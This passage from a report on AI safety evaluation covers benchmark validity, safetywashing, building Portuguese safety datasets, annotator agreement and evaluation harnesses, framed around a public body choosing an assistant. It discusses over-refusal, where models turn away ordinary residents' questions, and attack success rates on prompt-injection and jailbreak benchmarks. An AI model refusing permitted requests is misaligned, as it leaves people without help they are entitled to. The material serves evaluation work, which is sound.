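The AgentDojo figures also need an independent rerun. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed none of the planted instructions in InjecAgent but reportedly obeyed all of them in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues see this as a real weakness of capable agents that follow every instruction, and note that the models ranked similarly in most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. But they calculated the attack success rate as one minus AgentDojo's security score. If they had misread whether a high score means that attacks failed or succeeded, the rankings would be just as consistent.

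Wang and colleagues provide firmer evidence from a comparison of 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, using each benchmark's official code. The three rankings differed. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score, but on R-Judge, where models judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence, because the metric used depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completed and ignores whether it refused.

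R-Judge's main metric, F1, can rank a program that always answers "unsafe" above models that can tell some safe records from unsafe ones. About 52.7% of R-Judge's records are unsafe, so this program would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 52.7% and an F1 of 0.69. That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models with valid results.

### Whether a test measures what it claims to measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports the claim someone wants to make with it. A high score on a housing law quiz may be good evidence that a model knows the law, but it is weaker evidence that residents will get correct advice, because residents describe their situation vaguely and leave out facts the model would have to ask for.

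Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and they check it in several ways. They ask whether the tasks cover everything important about the quality and resemble the real setting. They also check whether scores agree with those from other tests of the same quality (convergent validity) and agree less with those from tests of different qualities (discriminant validity).

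In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied these ideas to 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. They filtered 46,114 papers from leading conferences with keywords and a language model, then divided the rest among 29 expert reviewers. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, as is the case for harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half of the papers gave any evidence of validity.

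The review covers benchmarks of every kind, and only 8% were about alignment, so its percentages may not hold for safety benchmarks. But Yu and colleagues found similar weaknesses in their sample of safety benchmarks. The main or only result was a pass-or-fail rate in 79% of them, and 68% tested single exchanges instead of conversations.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss much of what it claims to measure. Repeating a test therefore doesn't solve this problem.

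*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely benchmarks agree, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. It grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure. If two benchmarks in a group measure the same thing, they should rank the models similarly. For safety concepts, the correlations within a group were often weak. Benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks about the same concept.

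When two tests of bias agree only weakly, the body can't swap one for the other, or treat bias as covered because a model did well on one of them. Weak agreement doesn't prove that either test is bad, since they may rest on different but reasonable ideas of what bias is.

### Safety scores and general capability

A safety benchmark can also turn out to measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) conducted the first large study of this in *Safetywashing*. They combined the results of 12 capability tests, on subjects such as mathematics and common sense, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. Then they calculated how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

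About half of the benchmarks correlated closely with model capability. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations. For jailbreak tests, the correlations were between −0.28 and −0.43, so more capable models tended to do slightly worse. Ren and colleagues warned that a company could train a larger model and present its higher scores on the closely correlated benchmarks as progress in safety, which they called safetywashing.

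The models in that study are now several generations old, but later work supports parts of it. BBQ is a bias test made up of questions about members of different social groups. In one version, the text contains enough information to answer the questions, so a model with good reading comprehension will do well. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models scored higher on this version, and criticised developers for using it as a safety metric. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy still correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias test that developers report results for when they release a commercial model.

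Wang and colleagues showed that two metrics from the same benchmark can differ in how closely they track general capability. On R-Judge, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model recognised correlated with MMLU at only 0.16. It therefore makes little sense to label a whole benchmark as a capability test or a safety test.

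A deployer can worry less than a research funder about safety scores that rise with general capability. Ren and colleagues wanted safety research to concentrate on problems that will remain as models get larger, but the public-service body only needs a model that works. If a more capable model gives residents fewer false answers, that is a real improvement, whatever caused it. The body should not, however, count a capability result and a safety score that follows it as two separate pieces of evidence.

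*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compares 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. Models that did well on HarmBench usually did well on SORRY-Bench too (correlation 0.89), but they tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). Many models evidently refuse more of the harmful requests partly because they refuse more requests of every kind. AdvBench fell into a different statistical group from HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests.

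### Useful variety and avoidable incompatibility

Much of the disagreement between benchmarks is reasonable because different uses need different tests. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark for American teenagers who ask a chatbot about mental health. They took the frequency of each problem from a health survey and its severity from a clinical scale. A company that serves teenagers needs something like it. The public-service body would learn more from questions about rent support, which would not help that company. Variety also makes cheating harder, since a developer can tune a model for a few famous tests more easily than for many unfamiliar ones.

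Yu and colleagues note that safety scores have no fixed reference point, so halving a toxicity score may not halve the harm that users encounter. Supporters of standards can point to thermometers, which agree because they all refer to fixed physical points, such as the freezing point of water. Solanke wants every new benchmark to come with a register that explains exactly what each metric means, which judge scores it and how the results are aggregated.

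Li and colleagues go further, proposing that every agent benchmark report its threat model, the realism of its setting, a joint measure of safety and usefulness, the over-refusal rate, severity-weighted harm, confidence intervals over several runs, checks on any language-model judge, and the correlation with capability. They also want the field to agree on eight to ten benchmarks that everyone runs.

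The case for common reporting is much stronger than the case for a common suite. Nobody benefits when a paper leaves out the number of attempts, the identity of the judge or the treatment of invalid responses. In the material Li and colleagues reviewed, 26 of 45 entries lacked a basic fact such as the number of tasks or tools. Developers could add these facts without changing any test questions. Avoidable differences in test software add to the confusion.

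A common suite would make it easier to track progress across generations of models, but it would also give developers a fixed target and contain little about any particular service. For a researcher who tracks the whole field, the benefit may outweigh these drawbacks. The public-service body could use such a suite to shortlist models, but would still need its own tests to choose among them.

### A selection for the assistant

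The body has to decide which of several models to use and whether the complete assistant, with its filters, is fit to open to residents. It should include a benchmark only if the result could change one of those decisions. It can leave the agent benchmarks until later, since the assistant can't yet act for residents.

Next, the body can ask the six questions about harms, pressure, scoring unit, judge, aggregation and usefulness of each candidate benchmark, and remove duplicates. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench agree so closely that one of them is enough. The body shouldn't look for such overlaps by testing only a handful of models itself. Wang and colleagues saw a strong trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm in seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but it disappeared when they tested 18. When they drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least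 0.5, positive or negative.

Before running a test on real models, the body can work out what a program that always refuses would score, and what one that always answers would score. If either would score well, the test needs to be paired with another on which that program would score badly. This pairing produces a small set of tests, which the body should run in both languages. A Portuguese speaker will have to check any translated items.

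| What the body wants to know | Test | Figure to record |
|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant refuse harmful requests? | HarmBench or SORRY-Bench | Share refused, for each harm category |
| Can a persistent attacker get through? | The same requests inside known jailbreaks | Share of requests that succeed at least once in five attempts |
| Does the assistant refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous? | OR-Bench-Hard or XSTest | Share refused |
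| Does it help ordinary residents? | 400 typical questions about local services | Share refused, and share answered correctly under this year's rules |

Fifty questions would be too few for the last test. In Li and colleagues' results, a model with no failures in 50 tests has a 95% confidence interval for its failure rate that reaches 7%. With no failures in 400 tests, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 1%.

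The body should also keep the harm categories separate, because some requests are much more common than others. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often such requests occur in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a large collection of real chats, these topics made up 0.05% and 0.14% of requests. At these rates, the model would fail to refuse about 11 requests about self-harm and 69 involving hate or toxicity in every million requests. The estimate assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as the test items. The body's residents will also ask about different things from the users in that collection, so the body should use frequencies from its own logs once it has them.

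The ordinary questions about local services matter most for the final choice. OR-Bench-Hard is deliberately difficult, so its refusal rate is a poor estimate of how many residents the assistant will turn away. Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and 12% of ordinary questions, while model B refuses 93% and 2%. If one in 1,000 of the million monthly requests is harmful, A will answer 20 harmful requests and refuse 119,880 harmless ones. B will answer 70 harmful requests and refuse 19,980 harmless ones. A would score higher on a benchmark of harmful requests alone, but it prevents only 50 more harmful answers a month while refusing almost 100,000 more legitimate questions. The body should probably choose B, unless the results by category show that the extra 50 answers include some that could seriously hurt someone and that a filter can't catch.

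## Using and building open safety datasets

The public-service body will have to write the 400 ordinary questions about local services that it wants in its tests, because no benchmark contains them. It can take harmful requests from open datasets. Before collecting anything, it should decide what each set of items is for, because items used for one purpose often give misleading results when reused for another.

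### Training, calibration and testing

Developers use training data to change a model or filter, calibration data to choose its settings, and test data to measure the finished system. A filter's main setting is usually its threshold, the score above which it blocks a message. Many filters score each message from 0 to 1, and the deployer chooses the threshold.

Suppose the body runs its filter on 400 harmless questions and picks a threshold that blocks four of them. Because it chose the threshold using those questions, the resulting false-positive rate of 1% is not a reliable estimate for new ones. The rate on new questions might be 2%, which would mean blocking about 10,000 more harmless requests a month.

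Training items make poor test items, since the filter may have memorised them. Unused items from the same source can also overstate how well the filter works. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained existing guard models on items from seven datasets. Qwen3Guard-8B then had an F1 of 91 for detecting unsafe content on other items from those datasets, but only 37 on two datasets it had not been trained on.

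Part of that drop occurred because F1 tends to fall when unsafe items are rarer. The published scores imply that more than half of the items in the first test were unsafe, compared with at most a quarter in the second. The filter still did poorly on the two new datasets, where its accuracy was 81% and a program that called everything safe would have scored at least 76%.

Scores recorded during training are no substitute for a test either. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to make a Brazilian Portuguese model safer by training it on pairs of better and worse answers. In one attempt, the training score became perfect, but the answers the model wrote freely did not change. Training on examples of safe answers worked better.

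Each purpose also needs its own mix of items. *AprielGuard* (2025) balances harmful and harmless examples in its guard model's training data, because a classifier learns little from data in which harm is very rare. But to estimate how many residents a filter will turn away, the body needs harmless questions that resemble its real traffic.

### What the open datasets contain

*SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, is the first systematic review of open safety datasets. (A benchmark of harmful requests has the same name.) The latest version, published in 2025, covers 144 text datasets that appeared between June 2018 and December 2024. The researchers began with 44 datasets they knew, added 51 that other people suggested, and found 49 more by following references.

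Most of these datasets (112) are only for evaluation, and just six consist of good conversations written for training. About half of the datasets were written by hand, mostly by the researchers themselves. Language models generated all the items in 21 of the 102 datasets published since 2023. Very few datasets contain natural conversations between people and chatbots, so the body will learn little from them about how its residents write.

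Many safety datasets reuse items from older ones, which makes the supply look larger than it is. Of the 59 datasets published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their items from earlier datasets, compared with 10 of 43 in 2023.

Of the 144 datasets, 113 are only in English and ten only in Chinese. Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one single-language dataset each, and Portuguese has none. The other 16 datasets combine English with other languages.

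Model developers use few of these datasets. Röttger and colleagues looked at 29 releases of leading models up to July 2024. Sixteen reported a safety result, and 11 of those relied at least partly on undisclosed data. The 29 releases used only 14 open datasets in total, six of them just once.

A more recent audit, *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026), examined the Hausa, Swahili or French material in 20 datasets. The TukaBench paper describes 986 Hausa items in its jailbreak benchmark for African languages, but the public release contained 300. Another project advertised 17,150 annotated tweets in a folder that does not exist. Four Swahili datasets draw on the same pool of tweets, so testing a model on two of them does not give independent results. The search for datasets was not exhaustive, and one person rated each language section, but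 anyone can repeat these checks by opening the files and counting.

### Matching one set of labels to another

If the body joins several datasets to build a large test set, their labels may not match. Onuoha and colleagues found at least ten labelling schemes that did not correspond to one another. They compared the datasets using six categories adapted from a taxonomy by the Trust & Safety Professional Association, an organisation for people who moderate online services. Many guard models instead follow the 12 hazard categories of MLCommons, an industry and research consortium. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) includes the definitions it used for those 12. Three invented messages show what happens when someone converts labels from the six categories to the 12.

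| Message | Label among the six | Label among the 12 | Can software convert the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for ways to injure oneself | Self-harm | Suicide & Self-Harm | Yes |
| A request for help in posting an ex-partner's intimate photos | Sexual content | Sex-Related Crimes | No, the label splits |
| A request for a fake news report that the town hall is closing for good | Misinformation | None | No, there is no counterpart |

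In the six-category scheme, "sexual content" includes explicit writing, intimate images shared without consent, and sexualised depictions of children. MLCommons has a separate category for each, so a person has to read every item with that label to assign the right one. The fake report about the town hall fits none of the 12 MLCommons categories because it contains no professional advice and defames nobody. Converting from MLCommons to the six categories loses items too. A request for a neighbour's tax number belongs under Privacy in MLCommons but fits none of the six.

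The schemes also label different things. In *AILuminate* (2025), the paper on its benchmark, MLCommons defines harmful responses. A harmful request can receive a harmless refusal, so MLCommons needs to label the two separately. According to the paper, users can leave out sexual content and specialised advice where those categories don't suit an application, so one dataset may count an item as harmful and another may not.

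Even a simple division into safe and unsafe requires a choice about borderline examples. In *Aegis2.0* (2025), the majority label was "unsafe" for 15,012 of 29,048 examples and "Needs Caution" for 3,840. When training a permissive model, the developers counted the "Needs Caution" examples as safe, which made 52% of the dataset unsafe. Counting them as unsafe would raise the share to 65%.

Onuoha and colleagues have sensible rules for converting labels. They compare the labels' definitions rather than their names. If a label spans two categories, they record both and flag the split, and if no category fits, they leave the item outside the scheme. They also keep the original label so that someone else can redo the conversion.

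Relabelling can be a large job. Mo and colleagues merged nine datasets under 15 categories and used three language models to relabel all 32,460 items. All three models agreed on 20,133 items, and human annotators decided the other 12,327, or 38%. The researchers accepted the unanimous labels, so mistakes shared by all three models may remain in the data.

### Licences

Most open safety datasets allow broad use. In the review by Röttger and colleagues, 58 of the 144 datasets had the very permissive MIT licence, 15 prohibited commercial use, and 15 had no licence. Onuoha and colleagues point out that a missing licence is worse than a restrictive one because users can't tell whether they have permission. Writing to the creators is worthwhile, since at least five added a licence after Röttger and colleagues asked.

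Relabelling a dataset doesn't cancel the licence conditions on the original text. If the body combines three datasets, it must respect the licence of each and of any older data they contain. It should also check whether a "non-commercial" licence permits its own use, particularly if a company runs the tests for it. The simplest solution is to keep the items borrowed from each dataset in a separate file with their licence, so that the body can remove one set without rebuilding the others.

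### Writing test items in Portuguese

In *CLARIN-PT-LDB*, Silva, Gomes and Branco (2026) present a Portuguese benchmark for testing a model's safeguards, the first they knew of. They translated the 939 harmful requests in Do-Not-Answer, an English benchmark, with Google Translate and corrected the results by hand. The corrections mattered because Google Translate's generic "Portuguese" is Brazilian, and the researchers wanted European Portuguese.

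Translation can also change how harmful an item is. According to *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), machine translation into Hausa softened harmful language, so editors had to restore the harmful intent. They also adjusted the formality and replaced Western organisations with local ones. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) avoids this problem by using hate speech written in Portuguese rather than translated text. It gives the example of "watermelon", which can be a racial slur in American English but is not an insult in Portuguese.

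A good average score can hide such problems. Onuoha and colleagues describe UbuntuGuard, a dataset with a minimum translation quality score of 70. Its Hausa conversations scored 93, but its Hausa policy documents scored 66 and were released anyway. The body's material about benefits is more like the policy documents than the conversations, so the body should check translations of that material separately.

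The body should therefore have people write most of its Portuguese items from the start. Before they begin, staff need a written policy on what the assistant should answer, refuse or pass to a person, including in difficult cases. For example, a resident who asks what happens if she doesn't mention her partner's income may be planning fraud or trying to avoid a mistake. The policy could tell the assistant to explain the duty to report income and the penalties, but not to help her hide it.

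Staff can then count the topics in recent calls, letters and complaints, and ask for questions in the same proportions. Serious but rare cases, such as threats of self-harm, need extra items because a proportional sample might contain none. A reasonable target is 800 ordinary questions and 400 messages that the assistant should refuse or handle with special care.

The writers should be native speakers of different ages. For another benchmark, on Portuguese culture, Silva and colleagues had nine people independently propose questions and answers, from which other people chose. This is a good procedure, but all nine were students between 19 and 25, and the body also needs writers who know how pensioners ask about rent.

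Writers should leave out any details that residents would leave out when asking a question. Silva and colleagues point out that a Portuguese speaker who asks "What is the capital?" may mean Lisbon or Brasília. The body should include Brazilian Portuguese if its residents use it, and record which variety each item uses. Abdelnasser and colleagues tested models on 8,270 harmful requests in standard Arabic and five regional varieties, and found that results in standard Arabic did not predict how a model's safety would change in the regional varieties.

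### Measuring agreement between annotators

At least three people who did not write an item should independently label it under the policy. If they often disagree, the test cannot reliably show whether the assistant was right.

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two annotators agree, but some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

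Suppose two annotators label 100 messages. Both say "harmful" on 30 and both say "harmless" on 50. They disagree on the other 20, and each annotator says "harmful" on ten of those. The observed agreement is 80%. Each annotator said "harmful" 40 times and "harmless" 60 times, so by chance they would both say "harmful" on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of messages and both say "harmless" on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Chance agreement is therefore 52%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

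Kappa depends on how common harmful messages are. Suppose two annotators agree that two messages are harmful and 90 are harmless, but disagree on another eight, with each annotator calling four of those harmful. They agree on 92% of the messages, but kappa is only 0.29. The body should report the raw counts alongside kappa so that readers can interpret a low value. Cohen's kappa compares only two annotators at a time. With three, the body can report it for each pair or use a related measure such as Krippendorff's alpha.

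Onuoha and colleagues found figures for agreement between annotators in only six of the 25 language sections they audited, and published values vary widely. For AfriHate, a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech, kappa was 0.75 in Hausa and 0.55 in Swahili. It was 0.13 in the Kenyan part of XTREMESPEECH, even though that project had recruited local fact-checkers and documented its work carefully. These figures are only roughly comparable, because some projects calculate chance agreement differently.

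Onuoha and colleagues blame the category definitions in such cases more than the annotators. The Kenyan annotators had to separate derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech on a scale designed for several countries. Poor instructions could have the same effect, and it's impossible to tell the two causes apart from the numbers alone. Either way, the body should label about 100 items first, discuss the disagreements, rewrite the policy and try again with new items. In one Swahili project, kappa rose from 0.435 to 0.552 over successive rounds. When the full set is ready, another person can settle the remaining disagreements, but the body should keep the original labels.

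Repeated labelling costs money and also strains annotators. Each extra annotator has to read the same abuse, and in languages with few trained annotators, each person has to read more of it. For this reason, the makers of one Hausa dataset did not measure agreement between annotators. Onuoha and colleagues accept the reason but want dataset creators to state it. The body can reduce the strain by mixing in ordinary questions, limiting daily hours, letting people skip items and paying for breaks. It can also save repeated labelling for borderline messages, since those that plainly break the rules don't need three opinions.

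### Held-out items and the dataset card

The body can use half of the 1,200 messages for calibration and hold out the rest for the final test. It should put all of each writer's messages in the same half, since one person's questions often resemble each other and similar questions in both halves would again make the test too easy. The held-out half should also stay private to avoid contamination.

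A dataset card is a short document that tells users what a dataset contains and how people made it. Onuoha and colleagues recommend reporting the details for each language. The body's card should include:

- the number of items in each language and variety, and whether people wrote or translated them
- the policy, the categories and the source of any borrowed items
- the number and background of the annotators, and their agreement, or the reason for not measuring it
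- the licence, the intended use and known gaps
- the date, the version and a count of the items in the released files

### Data that the body cannot simply publish

Some material is too dangerous or too private for an open dataset. Many countries restrict collecting and sharing child sexual abuse material, even for research. Testers need correct answers to grade responses to questions about weapons, but publishing those answers could help someone build a weapon.

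Personal data is the problem the body is most likely to face. Real conversations would make the most realistic test items, but removing names and tax numbers may not hide who wrote them. In a village, a message from a baker with three children who has just lost his shop identifies him. Staff can use such a message to learn what residents ask, then write a new one about a different person with the same problem.

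With gated access, outsiders apply to use a dataset, and the owner can check who they are and set conditions. This suits dangerous technical questions that other testers need. But the owner can't take back a copy once someone has downloaded it. Honest users may also wait a long time for an answer, and nobody can repeat a published test if the owner stops replying. SalamahBench is available only on request, so its users depend on the owner to reply.

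Synthetic data avoids copying real people's messages. It works well for testing whether a filter masks tax numbers, since software can generate thousands in the right format, preferably from a range that the tax office doesn't use. It can also be used for training, and AprielGuard's training data is entirely synthetic. But Röttger and colleagues doubt that generated messages reproduce the messiness of real conversations. Synthetic data is also no solution for images of child abuse, because many countries ban generated images too.

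A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Organisations can share hashes of known abuse images without passing on the pictures. Hashes don't help with new images or with training an ordinary classifier, and the simplest kind changes completely if someone alters one pixel. More tolerant kinds still match after small edits, but occasionally match an innocent picture.

Hashes protect personal data poorly when there are few possible values. There are at most a billion nine-digit tax numbers, and an ordinary computer can calculate a plain hash for each in minutes and look for a match. So the body should not publish hashed tax numbers, but it can safely publish a hash of the whole held-out test file. If it later shows the file to an auditor, the auditor can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has changed the questions.

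## Running evaluations so that results can be compared

Once the public-service body has written its questions, it can test the candidate models. It needs a harness to put the same questions to each model in the same way, because how a test is run can affect a score more than the choice of model.

### From test item to score

A harness works through seven steps.

1. Load the items. The harness reads the test file and selects the questions to run. If it takes a random sample, the seed, a number that fixes the random choices, determines which ones.
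2. Apply the prompt template. The harness adds any examples or required answer format, and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction that tells the assistant what to do. The model's chat template then marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends.
3. Call the model. The harness sends the text along with settings such as the maximum length of the answer.
4. Run any tools. If the model asks to search the benefit rules, the harness runs the search, returns the result and calls the model again. This continues until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit.
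5. Score the response. A rule, a list of phrases or a judge decides whether it passes.
6. Aggregate the scores. The harness turns the individual verdicts into a rate.
7. Log the run. The harness saves the settings, responses and scores.

Anyone aggregating results has to decide how to count failed runs, but few reports mention this decision. Suppose 20 of the body's 400 ordinary questions time out, and the assistant answers 38 of the other 380 wrongly. The error rate is 10% if the body ignores the timeouts and 14.5% if it counts them as errors. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular repositories of training and evaluation code and found that none reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score. Most left out failures without showing how many there were, and some included them in the score.

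### Choosing a harness

| Harness | Maintainer | Main purpose | Use for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | EleutherAI, a non-profit research group | Standard benchmarks, especially for open-weight models | Checking that a compressed copy of the model still works well |
| HELM | Stanford University | Many benchmarks under common conditions | Comparing a model with published results |
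| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Custom tests, including conversations, tools and agents | Running the body's own questions |
| garak | NVIDIA | Scans for known weaknesses with ready-made attacks | Regular jailbreak tests |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Scripted attacks, including long conversations | Deeper tests by a security specialist |
| Moonshot | AI Verify Foundation, Singapore | Benchmarks and attack tests with a graphical interface | Tests by staff who don't write code |

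Inspect is probably the best main harness for the body, since it can test both the present assistant and a later version that uses tools. It also keeps good records. According to *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), Inspect puts the model, software versions, settings, scores and individual responses in one log, HELM spreads them over several files, and lm-evaluation-harness saves individual responses only as an option, which the body should turn on.

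An established organisation backs each of the six, but the body should still check for recent maintenance before choosing one. It should then use the same version throughout the comparison.

### Different scores from the same test

The best-known discrepancy concerns LLaMA-65B, an open-weight model from 2023. On MMLU, the general-knowledge test, it scored 48.8 with lm-evaluation-harness and 63.7 with another program. Masters and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in prompt templates and in how the programs extracted the model's answers. They say the higher score came from evaluation code written at Berkeley, while Batzner and colleagues say it came from HELM. A score's origin can become unclear in this way when people don't record it with the score.

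Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three older models and compared the results with the official ones item by item. In one benchmark, models judge whether two descriptions refer to the same product. Both runs used the same seed and the same 1,000 item IDs, but the items themselves were all different. A newer version of pandas, a data-processing library, had ordered a table's rows differently, so the same seed selected different products.

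In another benchmark, the official answers from the model Pythia-6.9B were empty. The model had started each answer with a line break, which was also the signal to stop, so HELM cut off the rest and scored the answers as zero. In the rerun, different software served the model and the answers were not empty. In a test of harmful requests, a scoring rule could easily count an empty answer as safe.

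Other reruns come closer to the original results. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper on a new family of language models, compares 18 published results with scores from its own harness. The median difference was about two points, but two results on coding tests differed by about 13 because the original scripts generated or processed the answers differently. Desai and colleagues excluded four of the 14 benchmarks they had adapted from HELM because their versions ranked three models differently from HELM's. With only three models, a small change in scores can reverse a ranking.

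Using a benchmark's official code still leaves some settings open to judgment. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, records what the documentation describes separately from what the released code does. Where the two conflict or leave something out, the auditor has to choose a setting, and another auditor might reasonably choose differently.

### Settings that change a score

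The system prompt can change how often a model refuses. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports a test in which adding one prompt raised a model's refusal rate from 59.0% to 78.5% for unsafe requests and from 13.2% to 24.0% for safe ones. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) similarly found that, across 13 models, system prompts mainly changed how readily the models refused, and had smaller and less consistent effects on how well they told safe requests from unsafe ones. The body should therefore test each model with the system prompt it intends to use.

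The chat template must match the one the model learned in training. If the harness omits the template's markers, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Prompt wording and layout also affect scores. Masters and colleagues cite a gap of up to 24.6 points on MMLU between the best and worst prompt templates for Mistral's models.

Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, to save memory. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) tested 11 four-bit copies of open-weight models. In seven, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points, although the general quality of the text held up. The largest drop was in a Llama model with only one billion parameters.

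*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports much smaller effects. The share of safe responses from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 83.3% to 80.6% with one quantisation method and 78.7% with another, while Gemma-7B hardly changed. Scores from repeated runs of the unquantised Llama model had a standard deviation of about three points, so chance could explain much of its decline. Since the effect depends on the model and the method, the body should test the exact file it will deploy.

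Sampling settings control how a model chooses each next piece of text. The most important is temperature, which makes the choice more random as it increases. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), models switched between refusing and complying on the same prompt 7.8% of the time at temperature 0 and 19.4% of the time at temperature 1. The paper recommends at least three samples per prompt.

A higher temperature affects the measured success rate more when a benchmark counts only the best of several attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) found that, for one Llama 2 chat model, the success rate of single attempts changed little with temperature. But at higher temperatures more prompts succeeded occasionally, so counting the best of many attempts produced a very high success rate.

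Refusal parsing means deciding from a model's text whether it has refused. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that sent each harmful request several times, unchanged. A check that only looked for refusal phrases gave an attack success rate of 100%. A judge model gave 50%, and an informal manual review gave about 42%.

*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) explains that detecting refusals by phrase matching produces errors in both directions. Its list of 22 phrases missed polite refusals that were worded differently, but counted answers as refusals if they began with an apology and then supplied the harmful content. An English list would miss almost every refusal in Portuguese.

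A judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested one judge model on the same HarmBench responses, using 12 sets of instructions with the same definition of harm. The measured share of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but only from 3.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1. Changes in wording alone caused much of the variation.

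Copyright requests, a quarter of the test, account for most of this effect. Their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points between instructions, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. Zhang had no human labels to help decide which instructions were best. The body should keep the full instructions and the judge's exact version, since the company behind a hosted judge may update it.

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, manages its memory and determines when it stops. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. Changing the scaffold can also reverse the order of two models, as in the results that Batzner and colleagues collected for CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific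 work. With Claude Code, Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% and the older Opus 4.1 scored 42.2%, but with another scaffold Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% and Opus 4.1 scored 51.1%.

Tools can have a similar effect. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) point out in *AstaBench* that one agent may outscore another because it can search a better source. Their benchmark gives agents standard search tools that return only papers from before a fixed date. In a safety test, an agent without a payment tool can't make a harmful payment, however badly its model behaves.

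### A common format for results

Every Eval Ever, launched in February 2026, is a shared format and public repository for evaluation results. Batzner and colleagues created it because results are scattered across papers, leaderboards and logs in incompatible formats, often without the settings that explain them. Each run gets one machine-readable record with these parts:

- the source, including whether the model's developer or someone else ran the test
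- the harness and its version
- the model, and the hosted service or local software that ran it
- the generation settings, such as temperature and maximum length
- the scores, with their range, uncertainty and whether higher is better
- optionally, a linked file with the individual prompts, responses and scores

Converters fill in much of this from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect logs. Contributors can leave unknown settings blank, so the repository can include older results. In May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. None of its 25 most frequent benchmarks is mainly a safety test, so the body will find its format more useful than its safety scores.

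Batzner and colleagues used the repository to compare agents' costs with their accuracy, estimate the difficulty of test questions and investigate the HELM reruns. They also found that two programs had reported perplexity in different units. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and developers use it to check whether compression has damaged a model. For Llama-2-7B, one program reported 5.47 and the other 8.79, because the first divided the total error by the number of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the second divided the same total by the number of words.

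### What Evaluation Cards add

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combine records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. They match different names for the same model and show each score with four kinds of information:

- whether the record has the basic settings needed to repeat the test
- how completely the benchmark is documented
- who reported the score, and which risks apply to the benchmark
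- whether scores from different set-ups or organisations diverge

A summary view explains these points in plain language, and a research view lists the missing or conflicting settings. The EvalEval Coalition runs both projects and, if two organisations report different scores, keeps them side by side.

Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 results. Of the resulting combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. For agent tests, every record lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Where developers and outsiders had both tested a model on the same benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

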